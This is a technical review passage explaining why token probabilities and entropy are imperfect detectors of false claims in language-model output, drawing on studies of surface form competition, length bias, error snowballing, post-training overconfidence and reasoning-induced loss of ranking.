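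Wording entropy can fall on words that don't state the fact. In the first row of the table, the four answers begin with four different words, so the first token has all 2 bits of entropy and the later tokens have none. The word "Paris" has a surprisal of 2 bits when it stands alone and zero in "It's Paris", although the model and the fact are the same. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) criticizes early token-level methods for the same problem, which can make a model that is certain of a fact look highly uncertain. Scoring only names and numbers, as Obeso and colleagues did, removes the noise on other words but doesn't help when the name itself has several forms.

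### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains how having several names for the same thing can lead language models to choose the wrong option in multiple-choice tests. Such tests are often run by computing the probability of each option's text and picking the highest. Unlike a person, who compares only the listed options, the model divides its probability among all possible strings. Asked what a human should use to submerge himself in water, it may give a lot of probability to "Bathtub". If the only sensible option on the list is "Whirlpool bath", the probability given to "Bathtub" doesn't count towards it, and "Puddle" can score higher.

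The surprisal of a single answer splits in the same way as the entropy, because the probability of a text is the probability of its meaning times the probability of the wording given that meaning:

$$-\log p(s \mid x) = -\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(s \mid c, x).$$

Suppose a model is asked which country in North America has the most people. It gives a combined probability of 0.9 to all the names for the United States, but only 0.005 to "U.S. of A.", and it gives 0.05 to "Canada". The surprisal of "U.S. of A." is 7.6 bits, of which about 0.15 bits come from uncertainty about the country and 7.5 from the choice of name. "Canada" has a surprisal of only 4.3 bits, so the true answer looks more doubtful than the false one. These numbers are invented, but Holtzman and colleagues report this reversal for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

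They also proposed a correction, which divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase is improbable in both places, so the division cancels much of the penalty for rarity. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on a set of common-sense questions and from 33% to 58% on a set of elementary science questions. But accuracy fell from 58% to 54% on a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. The gains don't prove that synonyms caused the earlier errors, since the division helps any rare answer, whether or not it has synonyms.

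The researchers designed a second experiment to remove the competition altogether. It used cause-and-effect pairs, such as "The bar closed because it was 3 AM". Changing the ending to "it was 3:30AM" lowered its log-probability from about −16 to −20, a factor of more than 50 if the logarithms are natural, although either time is a sensible reason for a bar to close. They then reversed the sentence and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after each time. The scored text was now the same in both cases, and both log-probabilities were about −12.

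Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probability does badly. Their results for the whole dataset are less clear than the example. Reversing the sentences made raw probability more accurate for four of the eight model sizes, less accurate for three, including the largest, and no different for one.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) works out when competition between wordings can change the model's choice. It measures this competition as the probability of all synonyms of the options, minus the probability of the options as written. If the probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, reassigning it cannot change the winner. For example, with 0.5 on the first option, 0.25 on the second and 0.2 on unlisted strings, the second could reach at most 0.45.

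This guarantee applies to choosing between options, and there is no equivalent guarantee for detecting errors. A detector compares a claim's score with a threshold or with the scores of other claims. If the unlisted 0.2 in the example belongs to synonyms of the first option, the model gives that answer a total probability of 0.7, but the detector uses 0.5. So a model can choose the right answer and still get a score that understates its confidence.

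### Topic, wording and value in one sentence

In a long answer, even the entropy of the meaning includes harmless variation, because two biographies can mention different facts and both be accurate. The three kinds of uncertainty that Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish take account of this. For short, they are topic (which claim comes next), wording and value (which fact to state). The chain rule applies again, and splits the entropy at a single position into three parts:

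$$H_t = H(\text{topic}) + H(\text{value} \mid \text{topic}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{topic, value}).$$

In a sentence about an invented artist, Anna Berg, "She studied painting and graduated in 1931", a model might give the word after "She studied" a probability of 1/2 for "painting", 1/4 for "art", 1/8 for "sculpture" and 1/8 for "in", which would start a claim about the place. The token entropy is then 1.75 bits. The choice between a field of study and a place accounts for 0.54 bits. If "art" is treated as another way to say "painting", as Fadeeva and colleagues do, the choice between those two words accounts for 0.69 bits. The remaining 0.52 bits, less than a third of the total, come from the choice between painting and sculpture, the only part that concerns what she studied.

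The table does the same for the whole sentence, with invented probabilities and whole words in place of tokens.

| Word written | Candidates at that position | Topic | Wording | Value | Total entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | She, Berg (1/2 each) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| studied | studied, married, moved, won (1/4 each) | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| painting | painting (1/2), art (1/4), sculpture, in (1/8 each) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 1.75 |
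| and | and (1/2), in, at (1/4 each) | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| graduated | graduated, finished (1/2 each) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| in | in (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1931 | 1931, 1932 (3/8 each), Norway (1/4) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| Whole sentence | | 4.85 | 2.69 | 1.27 | 8.81 |

Value makes up about a seventh of the total. The word with the highest entropy is "studied", where all four candidates could start a true sentence. A detector that uses only the field of study and the year still ranks them in the wrong order, giving "painting" 1.75 bits and "1931" 1.56, although the model is more uncertain about the year. The last row of candidates is based on a real case from Fadeeva and colleagues, in which "Norway" appeared among candidates that were otherwise years.

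In practice, the three parts overlap. "Art" is vaguer than "painting", and a model with poor information about an artist may well shift probability to the vaguer word. A model that doesn't know a graduation year may shift probability to a different topic. Some of the entropy from topic and wording may therefore be a weak sign of ignorance. Still, changing the topic or using a synonym doesn't make a sentence false, and Fadeeva and colleagues saw far fewer false alarms when they discounted both than when they used plain probability.

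### Where the entropy falls in real text

In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied short answers that OPT-13b, an open model, gave to questions about a passage. They deleted each token in turn, used a similarity model to measure how much the meaning changed, and compared that change with the token's share of the answer's total surprisal. Most of the surprisal came from tokens whose deletion barely changed the meaning. In the answer "density of an object", for example, "of" had a very high surprisal even though "density" had already answered the question.

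Part of this result arises because Duan and colleagues added up the shares of all tokens with similar relevance, and most tokens had low relevance. The deletion test can also miss important words. When Yeh and colleagues applied the method to biographies, deleting either half of "Santa Cruz" hardly changed the similarity score, so a place name could count as irrelevant.

The HalluEntity biographies fit the Anna Berg example. Surprisal produced more false alarms in the first six words of a sentence than later on. Only 9% of words in the first six were false, compared with 25% in the middle of a sentence and 36% in the last six. A writer picks the next topic at the start of a sentence, so many continuations are acceptable there. The difference in false alarms may be exaggerated, because the probabilities came from other models, which could not predict which topic ChatGPT would pick.

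Newer measurements come from research on step-by-step reasoning, where developers want to know which tokens to focus on in training. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined a million tokens of reasoning and found that only a minority had high entropy. It describes these as forks where the reasoning can take different directions. In *HTPO* (2026), the tokens with the highest average entropy were typically connectives such as "however", "therefore" and "because", while those with the lowest merely completed a word or a sentence. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disputes that high entropy marks decisions. Of the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, it found that fewer than 10% helped to plan the solution and most showed only variation in phrasing.

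Whether the forks are choices of direction or of phrase matters little for error detection, because both can be harmless. But some of the variation in reasoning is in calculations, which can be wrong, and connectives such as "therefore" are much more common in proofs than in biographies. None of these studies measures how much of the entropy in factual prose comes from topic, wording and value, so there is no measurement to compare with the one-seventh share in the invented sentence.

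Ignoring function words does not solve the problem. Fadeeva and colleagues tried this with plain probability on biographies by Vicuna 13b, an open model, and the AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.60 when function words were included. Much of the noise must therefore be on the content words.

### Why the problem grows with length

The number of possible wordings multiplies with every choice. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe this with a branching factor $B$, the effective number of options per token. It comes from the average entropy per token, and with entropy in bits and $N$ tokens it is

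$$B = 2^{H(S)/N}, \qquad \text{so the effective number of texts is } B^N.$$

Even at a branching factor of 1.2, a five-token answer has about 2.5 effective versions, a 30-token answer about 240 and a 200-token answer about 7 quadrillion. The step from five tokens to 30 is realistic, since asking for one brief but complete sentence instead of the briefest possible answer made the output about six times as long in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024).

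Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor tends to fall as a text goes on, so real growth is usually slower than a constant $B$ suggests. Training a model to follow instructions also reduces the branching factor, by a factor of two to five overall and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. Chat models should therefore have less harmless variation than their base models. But the branching factor counts tokens without regard to meaning, so a low value doesn't show whether the remaining entropy reflects uncertainty about phrasing or about facts.

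What makes errors hard to find is less the average amount of wording entropy than the way it varies from claim to claim. Suppose that the surprisal due to wording has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ bits per claim, so that $\sigma^2$ is the paraphrase variance, and that a false claim adds $\Delta$ bits of its own. If the variation is independent from claim to claim, the summed score of an answer with $K$ claims has a signal-to-noise ratio of

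$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{K}}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and $\Delta = 6$, the ratio is 3 for an answer with one claim and 0.3 for an answer with 100. The false claim's 6 bits stand out in the short answer, where wording noise has a standard deviation of 2 bits, but not in the long one, where it is 20 bits.

### What length normalisation corrects

Dividing the score by the number of tokens corrects for long answers having higher sums simply because they have more terms, but it doesn't improve the ratio of signal to noise. In a 1,000-token answer, 6 bits of signal and 20 bits of noise become 0.006 and 0.020 bits per token. Scoring each claim separately helps more because it keeps the wording noise of the other 99 claims out of the score. The noise from the claim's own wording and any doubt about the topic remain.

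Normalisation can also bias the score in the opposite direction, towards longer answers. In the Paris example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" both have a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits of surprisal. Counting words as tokens, the short answer averages 2 bits per token and the long one 0.5, so the long answer looks much more certain. The extra words lower the average because they are easy to predict once the sentence has begun.

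Kuhn and colleagues point out that normalising by length amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes roughly true. In their tests, normalisation made a large difference on questions about a passage, where answers varied in length, but none on trivia, where nearly all answers were short. Holtzman and colleagues also found mixed results on multiple-choice tasks. With the largest GPT-3, averaging raised accuracy at choosing the continuation of a passage from 58% to 77%, but lowered it on common-sense questions from 61% to 57%. They suggest that averaging helps partly because phrases with more tokens tend to be rarer, so dividing by the number of tokens offsets some of the penalty for unusual wording.

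In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how much length bias remains after normalisation. They had Llama-3.1-8B translate sentences, summarise news articles and solve school mathematics problems, then fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score against output length. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole sequence rose with length, as expected. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which are supposed to be independent of length, fell as outputs got longer. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so neither trend reflected a real change in the quality of the translations.

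Their remedy is to subtract the fitted line from the score:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha N + \beta),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept of the line. This improved the ranking of outputs in most of their tests, including for scores that were already averages. In mathematics and summarisation, length does go with quality. Longer solutions were more often wrong and longer summaries were slightly better, so the researchers needed examples with known quality to put that part of the trend back. The correction also depends only on length. Two sentences with the same number of tokens get the same adjustment, and a true claim in unusual words can still score as more doubtful than a false one in familiar words.

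## How can a false claim be written with high confidence?

Token scores miss a false claim when every token in it has a high probability, so no useful threshold would flag it. Variation in topic and wording explains why the scores flag so many true claims, but it doesn't explain these misses. One common cause is that the model conditions each probability on all the text so far, including any mistakes in it.

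### After the first wrong token

Suppose Anna Berg, the invented artist from the last section, studied in Oslo, but a model writes that she studied at "the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts in Copenhagen". The table gives invented probabilities, again with whole words in place of tokens.

| Word written | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Royal | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Danish | 0.50 | 1.00 |
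| Academy | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fine | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Arts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| in | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Copenhagen | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Nearly all the uncertainty about the school is in the first two words of its name. After "Royal Danish" there is only one likely way to finish the name, so the other four words have almost no surprisal. The average over the whole name is 0.51 bits, less than the surprisal of the harmless "in". Taking the highest score in each entity, as Obeso and colleagues did, avoids this dilution and gives the name a score of 2 bits. But it doesn't help with "Copenhagen", a second false entity, which has only one score, 0.03 bits.

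The model may still give Copenhagen a low probability overall. Let $a$ be the claim that Berg went to this academy and $b$ the claim that she studied in Copenhagen. Then

$$p(b \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\,p(b \mid a, x) + p(\text{not } a \mid x)\,p(b \mid \text{not } a, x).$$

Based on the first two words, $p(a \mid x)$ is about 1/8. If the chance of Copenhagen is 0.98 with this academy and 0.01 without it, the overall chance of Copenhagen, $p(b \mid x)$, is about 0.13. The token score for "Copenhagen" is based on the 0.98, but 0.13 is closer to what a reader wants to know.

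*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) measured this effect on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries based on source documents. Annotators had marked each passage that contradicted its source or had no support in it. Snel and Oh recomputed the next-token distributions for four older open models (three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral) and calculated a separate AUROC for each position in the marked passages. With entropy or perplexity, the AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a passage but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones. The median passage had six to eight tokens, so these measures barely distinguished most of the false tokens from true ones.

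Even the 0.8 is probably too favourable, because the comparison group contained all the unmarked tokens. Many of these were in the middle of a word or phrase, where entropy is low anyway. A detector has to distinguish the start of a false phrase from the start of a true one, which is harder. The first-token result also varied widely between responses.

In the same collection, Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that the probability of a word being false is 0.902 after a false word but only 0.006 after a true one. Part of this difference arises because annotators mark whole phrases rather than scattered words. Still, a doubtful first token is useful evidence about the words after it. Itkin trained a network to read 33 features of each word in sequence, including surprisal under a small outside model and overlap with the source. Its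 AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier that used the same features one word at a time.

The HalluEntity biographies show a similar pattern within sentences. False words become much more common towards the end of a sentence, and Yeh and colleagues found that surprisal missed a larger proportion of them there. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, for instance, surprisal was higher for "Fernandinho began" than for "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" later in the same sentence. An earlier mention of a "Ukrainian club" had probably made the club's name easy to predict.

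Grammar accounts for some of the rise in errors. A sentence in a biography tends to begin with its subject, which the prompt has already supplied, and end with details such as places and dates. Only 13% of the words in people's names were false, compared with 36% of numbers. The probabilities came from models other than ChatGPT, but that matters less here because any model will assign a high probability to Shakhtar Donetsk after the words "Ukrainian club".

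Focus, the best method in that study, includes uncertainty about earlier tokens in each keyword's score. It adds 0.9 times a weighted average of the earlier tokens' scores, with each token weighted by how strongly the model attends to it. As a result, its miss rate fell towards the end of the sentence, while the miss rate of plain surprisal rose. However, its false alarm rate increased, because true details can also follow an uncertain word.

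### When one error leads to another

A false claim can also raise the probability of further false claims that support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this with ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models at the time. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that a model of this kind should not be able to answer reliably in a single step:

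- whether a number is prime (all of them were);
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had);
- whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities (it never did).

The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 96% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%, and both went on to justify their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. The researchers then started a new conversation and asked the same model about the false supporting claim alone, such as whether 13 divides 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. Most of these claims were likely continuations of a wrong first word, since the models had the knowledge to reject them.

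A general tendency to say "No" is a simpler explanation for part of this result. The correct reply to the follow-up question was always "No", so a model with this tendency would do well on it. On the prime numbers, the same tendency would also produce the original mistake. It can't explain the original mistakes in the other two sets, where the model said "Yes".

Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The models then got all the senator questions right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the prime numbers and 30% on the flights. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed error in about 95% of cases. For example, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then invented the third.

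This experiment shows that models write false claims in support of earlier ones, but it doesn't measure how much the earlier text matters. Amit and colleagues measured this with their SALT benchmark. Across its tasks, when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. This doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, because a hard problem causes both. To test for that effect, they edited the earlier items in some answers, replacing correct ones with random wrong ones or wrong ones with correct ones, and had the model write the next item again. They used the DNA task, where each letter depends only on the matching letter of the input, so the edits don't change the correct answer for later items.

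On average, adding errors lowered the chance that the next item was correct by 23 percentage points, while correcting errors raised it by 12. Added errors had at least twice the effect of corrections in every version of the analysis. Itkin cites a similar asymmetry in a 2026 experiment by Akarlar, where researchers copied internal activations from one response to another. Activations from a false response corrupted a correct one in 87.5% of cases, but activations from a correct response repaired a false one in only 33.3%.

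Amit and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the whole preceding answer matters about twice as much as that of the last ten items. In their regressions, going from all wrong to all correct corresponds to a gain of 37 percentage points for the whole answer so far and 19 points for the last ten items, with each estimate adjusted for the other. But the 37 points are usually spread over more than ten items. With 50 earlier items, each accounts for about 0.7 points, and each of the last ten adds a further 1.9, so a single recent error is more harmful than a single old one.

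### Errors and length

Errors can accumulate over a long answer, but length may also reduce accuracy by itself. Amit and colleagues could not vary length at random, so they estimated its effect by comparing items at different positions while holding the share of earlier correct items fixed. The estimated chance that the next item was correct fell from 0.92 at the start of the answer to about 0.23 at the greatest length when all earlier items were correct, and from 0.25 to 0.02 when all were wrong. About 95% of the drop occurred within the first 67 items.

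The researchers' estimates don't clearly support their description of earlier errors as the main driver and length as a limited background effect. At the start of an answer, the gap between an all-correct and an all-wrong history is 0.67, but an all-correct history still loses 0.69 over the full length. Leaving earlier errors out of the model raises the average drop with length only from 0.43 to 0.50, so earlier errors explain about a seventh of that drop. However, the researchers didn't vary length experimentally, and later positions may differ in other ways.

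Prose may also behave differently from DNA sequences and random letters. The phrase "Ukrainian club" makes some names far more likely than others, whereas a wrong letter in a DNA sequence has no meaning that a later letter could support. Random letters may do harm for a reason specific to copying, which is that they make it harder for the model to keep its place in the input.

Across SALT's tasks, the model's confidence doesn't fall enough to match its declining accuracy over the course of an answer, which makes errors harder to detect. Amit and colleagues used average token probability as the confidence in each item and found that calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Since accuracy was falling, the most likely explanation is overconfidence. Rescaling the scores with data on how often they were right reduced the calibration error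 in most of the answer, but this doesn't make the scores more useful for identifying which items are wrong.

### False claims that were likely from the start

A model can make a confident error without an earlier mistake when its training text is wrong. If nine in ten training passages about an event give the wrong date, a model that predicts its training text well will give that date a probability of about 0.9, or a surprisal of about 0.15 bits. Its token probabilities then contain no sign that the date is wrong. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists false and outdated training text among the causes of hallucination.

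Confident errors are harder to explain when the model can usually answer the question correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors, excluding those a model repeats because it has learned them. They tested open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on questions from Google searches. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with random sampling.

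They then asked the same questions using two other prompts. One began with a child asking for help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, introduced two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test and could gain points by guessing. Some of the answers were now wrong. The researchers measured the certainty of each answer in three ways: the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

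Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold. With the child prompt, about a fifth of the errors by Mistral's base model had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. Certainty on wrong answers was as high for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 as for the 9-billion version, or slightly higher.

Many questions produced confident errors in both settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error in at least one setting had one in both, compared with under 4% for random selections of errors. Chance fluctuations in certainty therefore can't explain all these cases.

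The researchers selected questions the models could answer and used prompts that make mistakes more likely, so the 10–40% is a share of the errors made under those conditions, not of all false claims. When a model continues a conversation in which Bob is the weaker student, it could reasonably give a wrong answer a high probability, because Bob might well say it. That explanation doesn't apply to the child prompt, where no character has a reason to answer badly. The answers were also at most ten tokens long. The study therefore shows that confident errors exist even when a model has the right information, but it doesn't measure how common they are in a typical biography.

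### Training after pretraining

Developers train a pretrained model further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. In the study by Simhi and colleagues, this training made errors more confident. About a fifth of the errors by Mistral's instruction-tuned model had a first-token probability of at least 0.9, compared with at least 0.5 for the same share of the base model's errors. Simhi and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already described poorer calibration after instruction tuning.

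Kalai and colleagues point to an incentive that could add to the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance $p$ of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model a confidence target $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

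$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a guess with a 40% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average.

Rewarding guesses explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not yet why its guess should have a high probability. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the information in a model supports three possible birthplaces with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. In pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model gives the three places exactly those probabilities, so the first has a surprisal of 1.3 bits. If later training rewards only correct answers, and the model answers with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the expected reward is

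$$0.4\,q_1 + 0.35\,q_2 + 0.25\,q_3.$$

The best policy is to answer with the first place every time. This raises the expected reward from 0.345 to 0.4 and reduces the surprisal of the answer to zero, although the answer is still wrong 60% of the time.

Real training stops well short of this extreme, and developers often penalise large departures from the earlier model. Losing calibration doesn't have to harm a detector, as long as doubtful answers still have a lower probability than safe ones. A simple temperature correction worked for Kadavath and colleagues, which suggests that much of the information had survived the later training.

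### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this seems to affect how well their confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same design and size, scoring only the final answers. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78.2% and lowered calibration error by 60.8%, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.70 would drop to about 0.54. Calibration improved entirely because the models were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to their already high confidence.

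The size of the drop in AUROC is much less certain than its direction. An appendix to the same paper gives median drops of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, and 11.6% for reasoning models given the same prompt. A few models with very large drops could explain why the headline figure is so much higher. The mistakes that remain in a more accurate model may also be harder to detect, which would lower the AUROC even if reasoning had no direct effect on the probabilities.

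Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, provide evidence of a direct effect. They tested models that answer questions about images, and scored how well the token entropy of the final answer ranked wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version that Alibaba trained to reason. Accuracy is in brackets.

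| Task | Direct answer | Prompt to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying pet breeds | 0.74 (79%) | 0.21 (76%) | 0.09 (77%) |
| Questions that need general knowledge | 0.51 (56%) | 0.17 (52%) | 0.07 (56%) |
| Expert-level questions | 0.48 (38%) | 0.38 (46%) | 0.40 (57%) |
| Mathematics with images | 0.41 (64%) | 0.17 (70%) | −0.06 (80%) |

On the first two tasks, the ranking collapsed while accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, so a shortage of easy-to-detect errors can't be the main cause there. The effect depends on the task, since the ranking worsened much less on the expert-level questions.

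Welch and colleagues propose that the model's earlier text commits it to an answer, which is also why "Copenhagen" is predictable after "Royal Danish". The reasoning has often stated the answer before the model writes its final answer, so the model only has to repeat it. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the probability of the wrong answer, 3 inches, rose sharply as the reasoning approached it. Answers that appeared more often in the reasoning also had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning by itself went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the higher probabilities.

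The researchers tested this explanation by editing the reasoning. In 3,900 cases from the general-knowledge task, they replaced each mention of the final answer with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking score for sequence probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is the most direct evidence that repeating an earlier conclusion hides uncertainty, because the answers and their accuracy stayed the same. The results were less clear in mathematics, where blanking out random tokens did considerable damage, probably because it broke the calculations.

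*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a similar result for text-only models. The study used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning, so the two modes could be compared without changing the model's parameters. Althoubi combined six confidence signals in one formula to predict whether an answer was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of 0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it, so a more probable answer counted as evidence of an error when the model used reasoning.

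This reversal did not occur in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 without reasoning and −0.379 with it). Because the six signals overlap, the weight describes only what log-probability adds to the other five, so a negative weight does not mean that log-probability would predict in the wrong direction if used alone.

Althoubi also found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The match rate rose on all five benchmarks for both model sizes. This is a problem for methods that look for disagreement between several answers, although Welch and colleagues found that agreement between answers was still a useful signal on most of their tasks.

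Apart from SALT's lists, these studies of reasoning used questions with a single short answer. In a biography, the reasoning might mention only some of the facts, and the model would choose the rest while writing. The loss of ranking could therefore be smaller for claims the reasoning leaves out, but none of the three studies tested this.

*RL-ARC* (2026) trains reasoning models to state in words their confidence in both their reasoning and their answer, and reports better calibration at similar accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions. These statements give users a separate estimate of doubt, but the token probabilities still lose information when a model repeats its own conclusion.

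## Can token probabilities tell ignorance from legitimate variety?

Token entropy can be high because the model lacks a fact or because several continuations are equally good. Most informed writers would continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" the same way, so a wide spread in a model's probabilities at that point reflects missing knowledge. "Vänern is" could begin many true sentences, so the spread would remain however much the model had learned. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) uses these two prompts to illustrate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty exists because several outputs are acceptable or the outcome is random, and no amount of data removes it. A detector of false claims needs to measure epistemic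 uncertainty, but token entropy mixes the two.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to separate the two parts is to compare several models that fit the training data about equally well. Let $\theta$ stand for one of these models and $Y$ for the answer. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard formula:

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(Y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

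The total is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models. Once we fix a single model, there is no more doubt about which model is right, so the standard reading treats any entropy that remains as aleatoric. The second term, the mutual information between answer and model, measures how much the models disagree. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it is the average divergence from the average prediction:

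$$I(Y;\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p).$$

Suppose an ensemble of four models answers two questions, one about French cities and one about Anna Berg, the invented artist from earlier sections.

| Question | Prediction of each model | Total entropy | Average entropy of one model | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a city in France | Paris, Lyon, Nice or Lille (1/4 each) | ln 4 | ln 4 | 0 |
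| Where was Anna Berg born? | One town with certainty, a different one for each model | ln 4 | 0 | ln 4 |

In both rows, the average prediction gives each of four answers a probability of 1/4, so its entropy is ln 4 (about 1.39 nats, or 2 bits). Mutual information separates the two cases because the models' predictions match for the cities and differ for the birthplace.

With a single model, the average prediction is the model's own, so the mutual information is always zero. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) accordingly assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to any predictor with just one distribution. A model that gives probability 1/4 to each of four possible birthplaces therefore has the same entropy, and the same split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, as one that gives 1/4 to each of four French cities.

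No cleverer formula can get around this. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the model's distribution $p$ and the true distribution of answers $p^*$:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

For any model distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the gap between $p$ and the true distribution is zero if the two are equal. If the only true answer is the one the model considers least likely, its probability under $p$ is at most $1/K$, so the gap is at least $\log K$. Any score that depends only on $p$ has the same value in both cases. The proof covers only the distribution over answers to one prompt, so it leaves open whether a second prompt, a second model or the model's internal activations could provide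 the missing information.

Ensembles can also confuse ignorance with legitimate variety, in either direction. If all four models gave 1/4 to each of the same four towns, the mutual information would be zero, and the formula would class their shared ignorance as legitimate variety. Models trained on much the same text could easily share such a gap. Conversely, if each model always named a different French city, the mutual information would be ln 4, even though the average prediction would match the four valid answers perfectly. Tomov and colleagues prove a general version of this second case.

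### Why open-ended prompts are full of variety

At each new claim in a biography, the model can choose between many true things to say and many ways to word them, just as it can choose between many correct answers to "Name a city in France". *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) works out the simplest case. If a prompt has $N$ equally valid completions and the model splits its probability equally among them, each has probability $1/N$ and surprisal $\log N$, even though the model has made no mistake.

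A model can have higher entropy because it knows more. A model choosing among 64 equally likely true facts about a president has 6 bits of entropy, while one guessing among four equally likely birthplaces for an obscure painter has 2 bits. A threshold that catches the guess would also flag the choice among true facts. Real models will not spread their probability so evenly, but Goloburda and colleagues cite a similar finding from *MAQA* (2024), a set of questions with several correct answers. As the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls, while the probability of all valid answers together stays about the same.

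Questions with a single true answer avoid this problem, which helps explain the good results on trivia. For these questions, the epistemic gap is the surprisal of the true answer, $-\log p(y^*)$. If the model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, this surprisal is at least ln 4 whichever answer is true, so high entropy guarantees a large gap.

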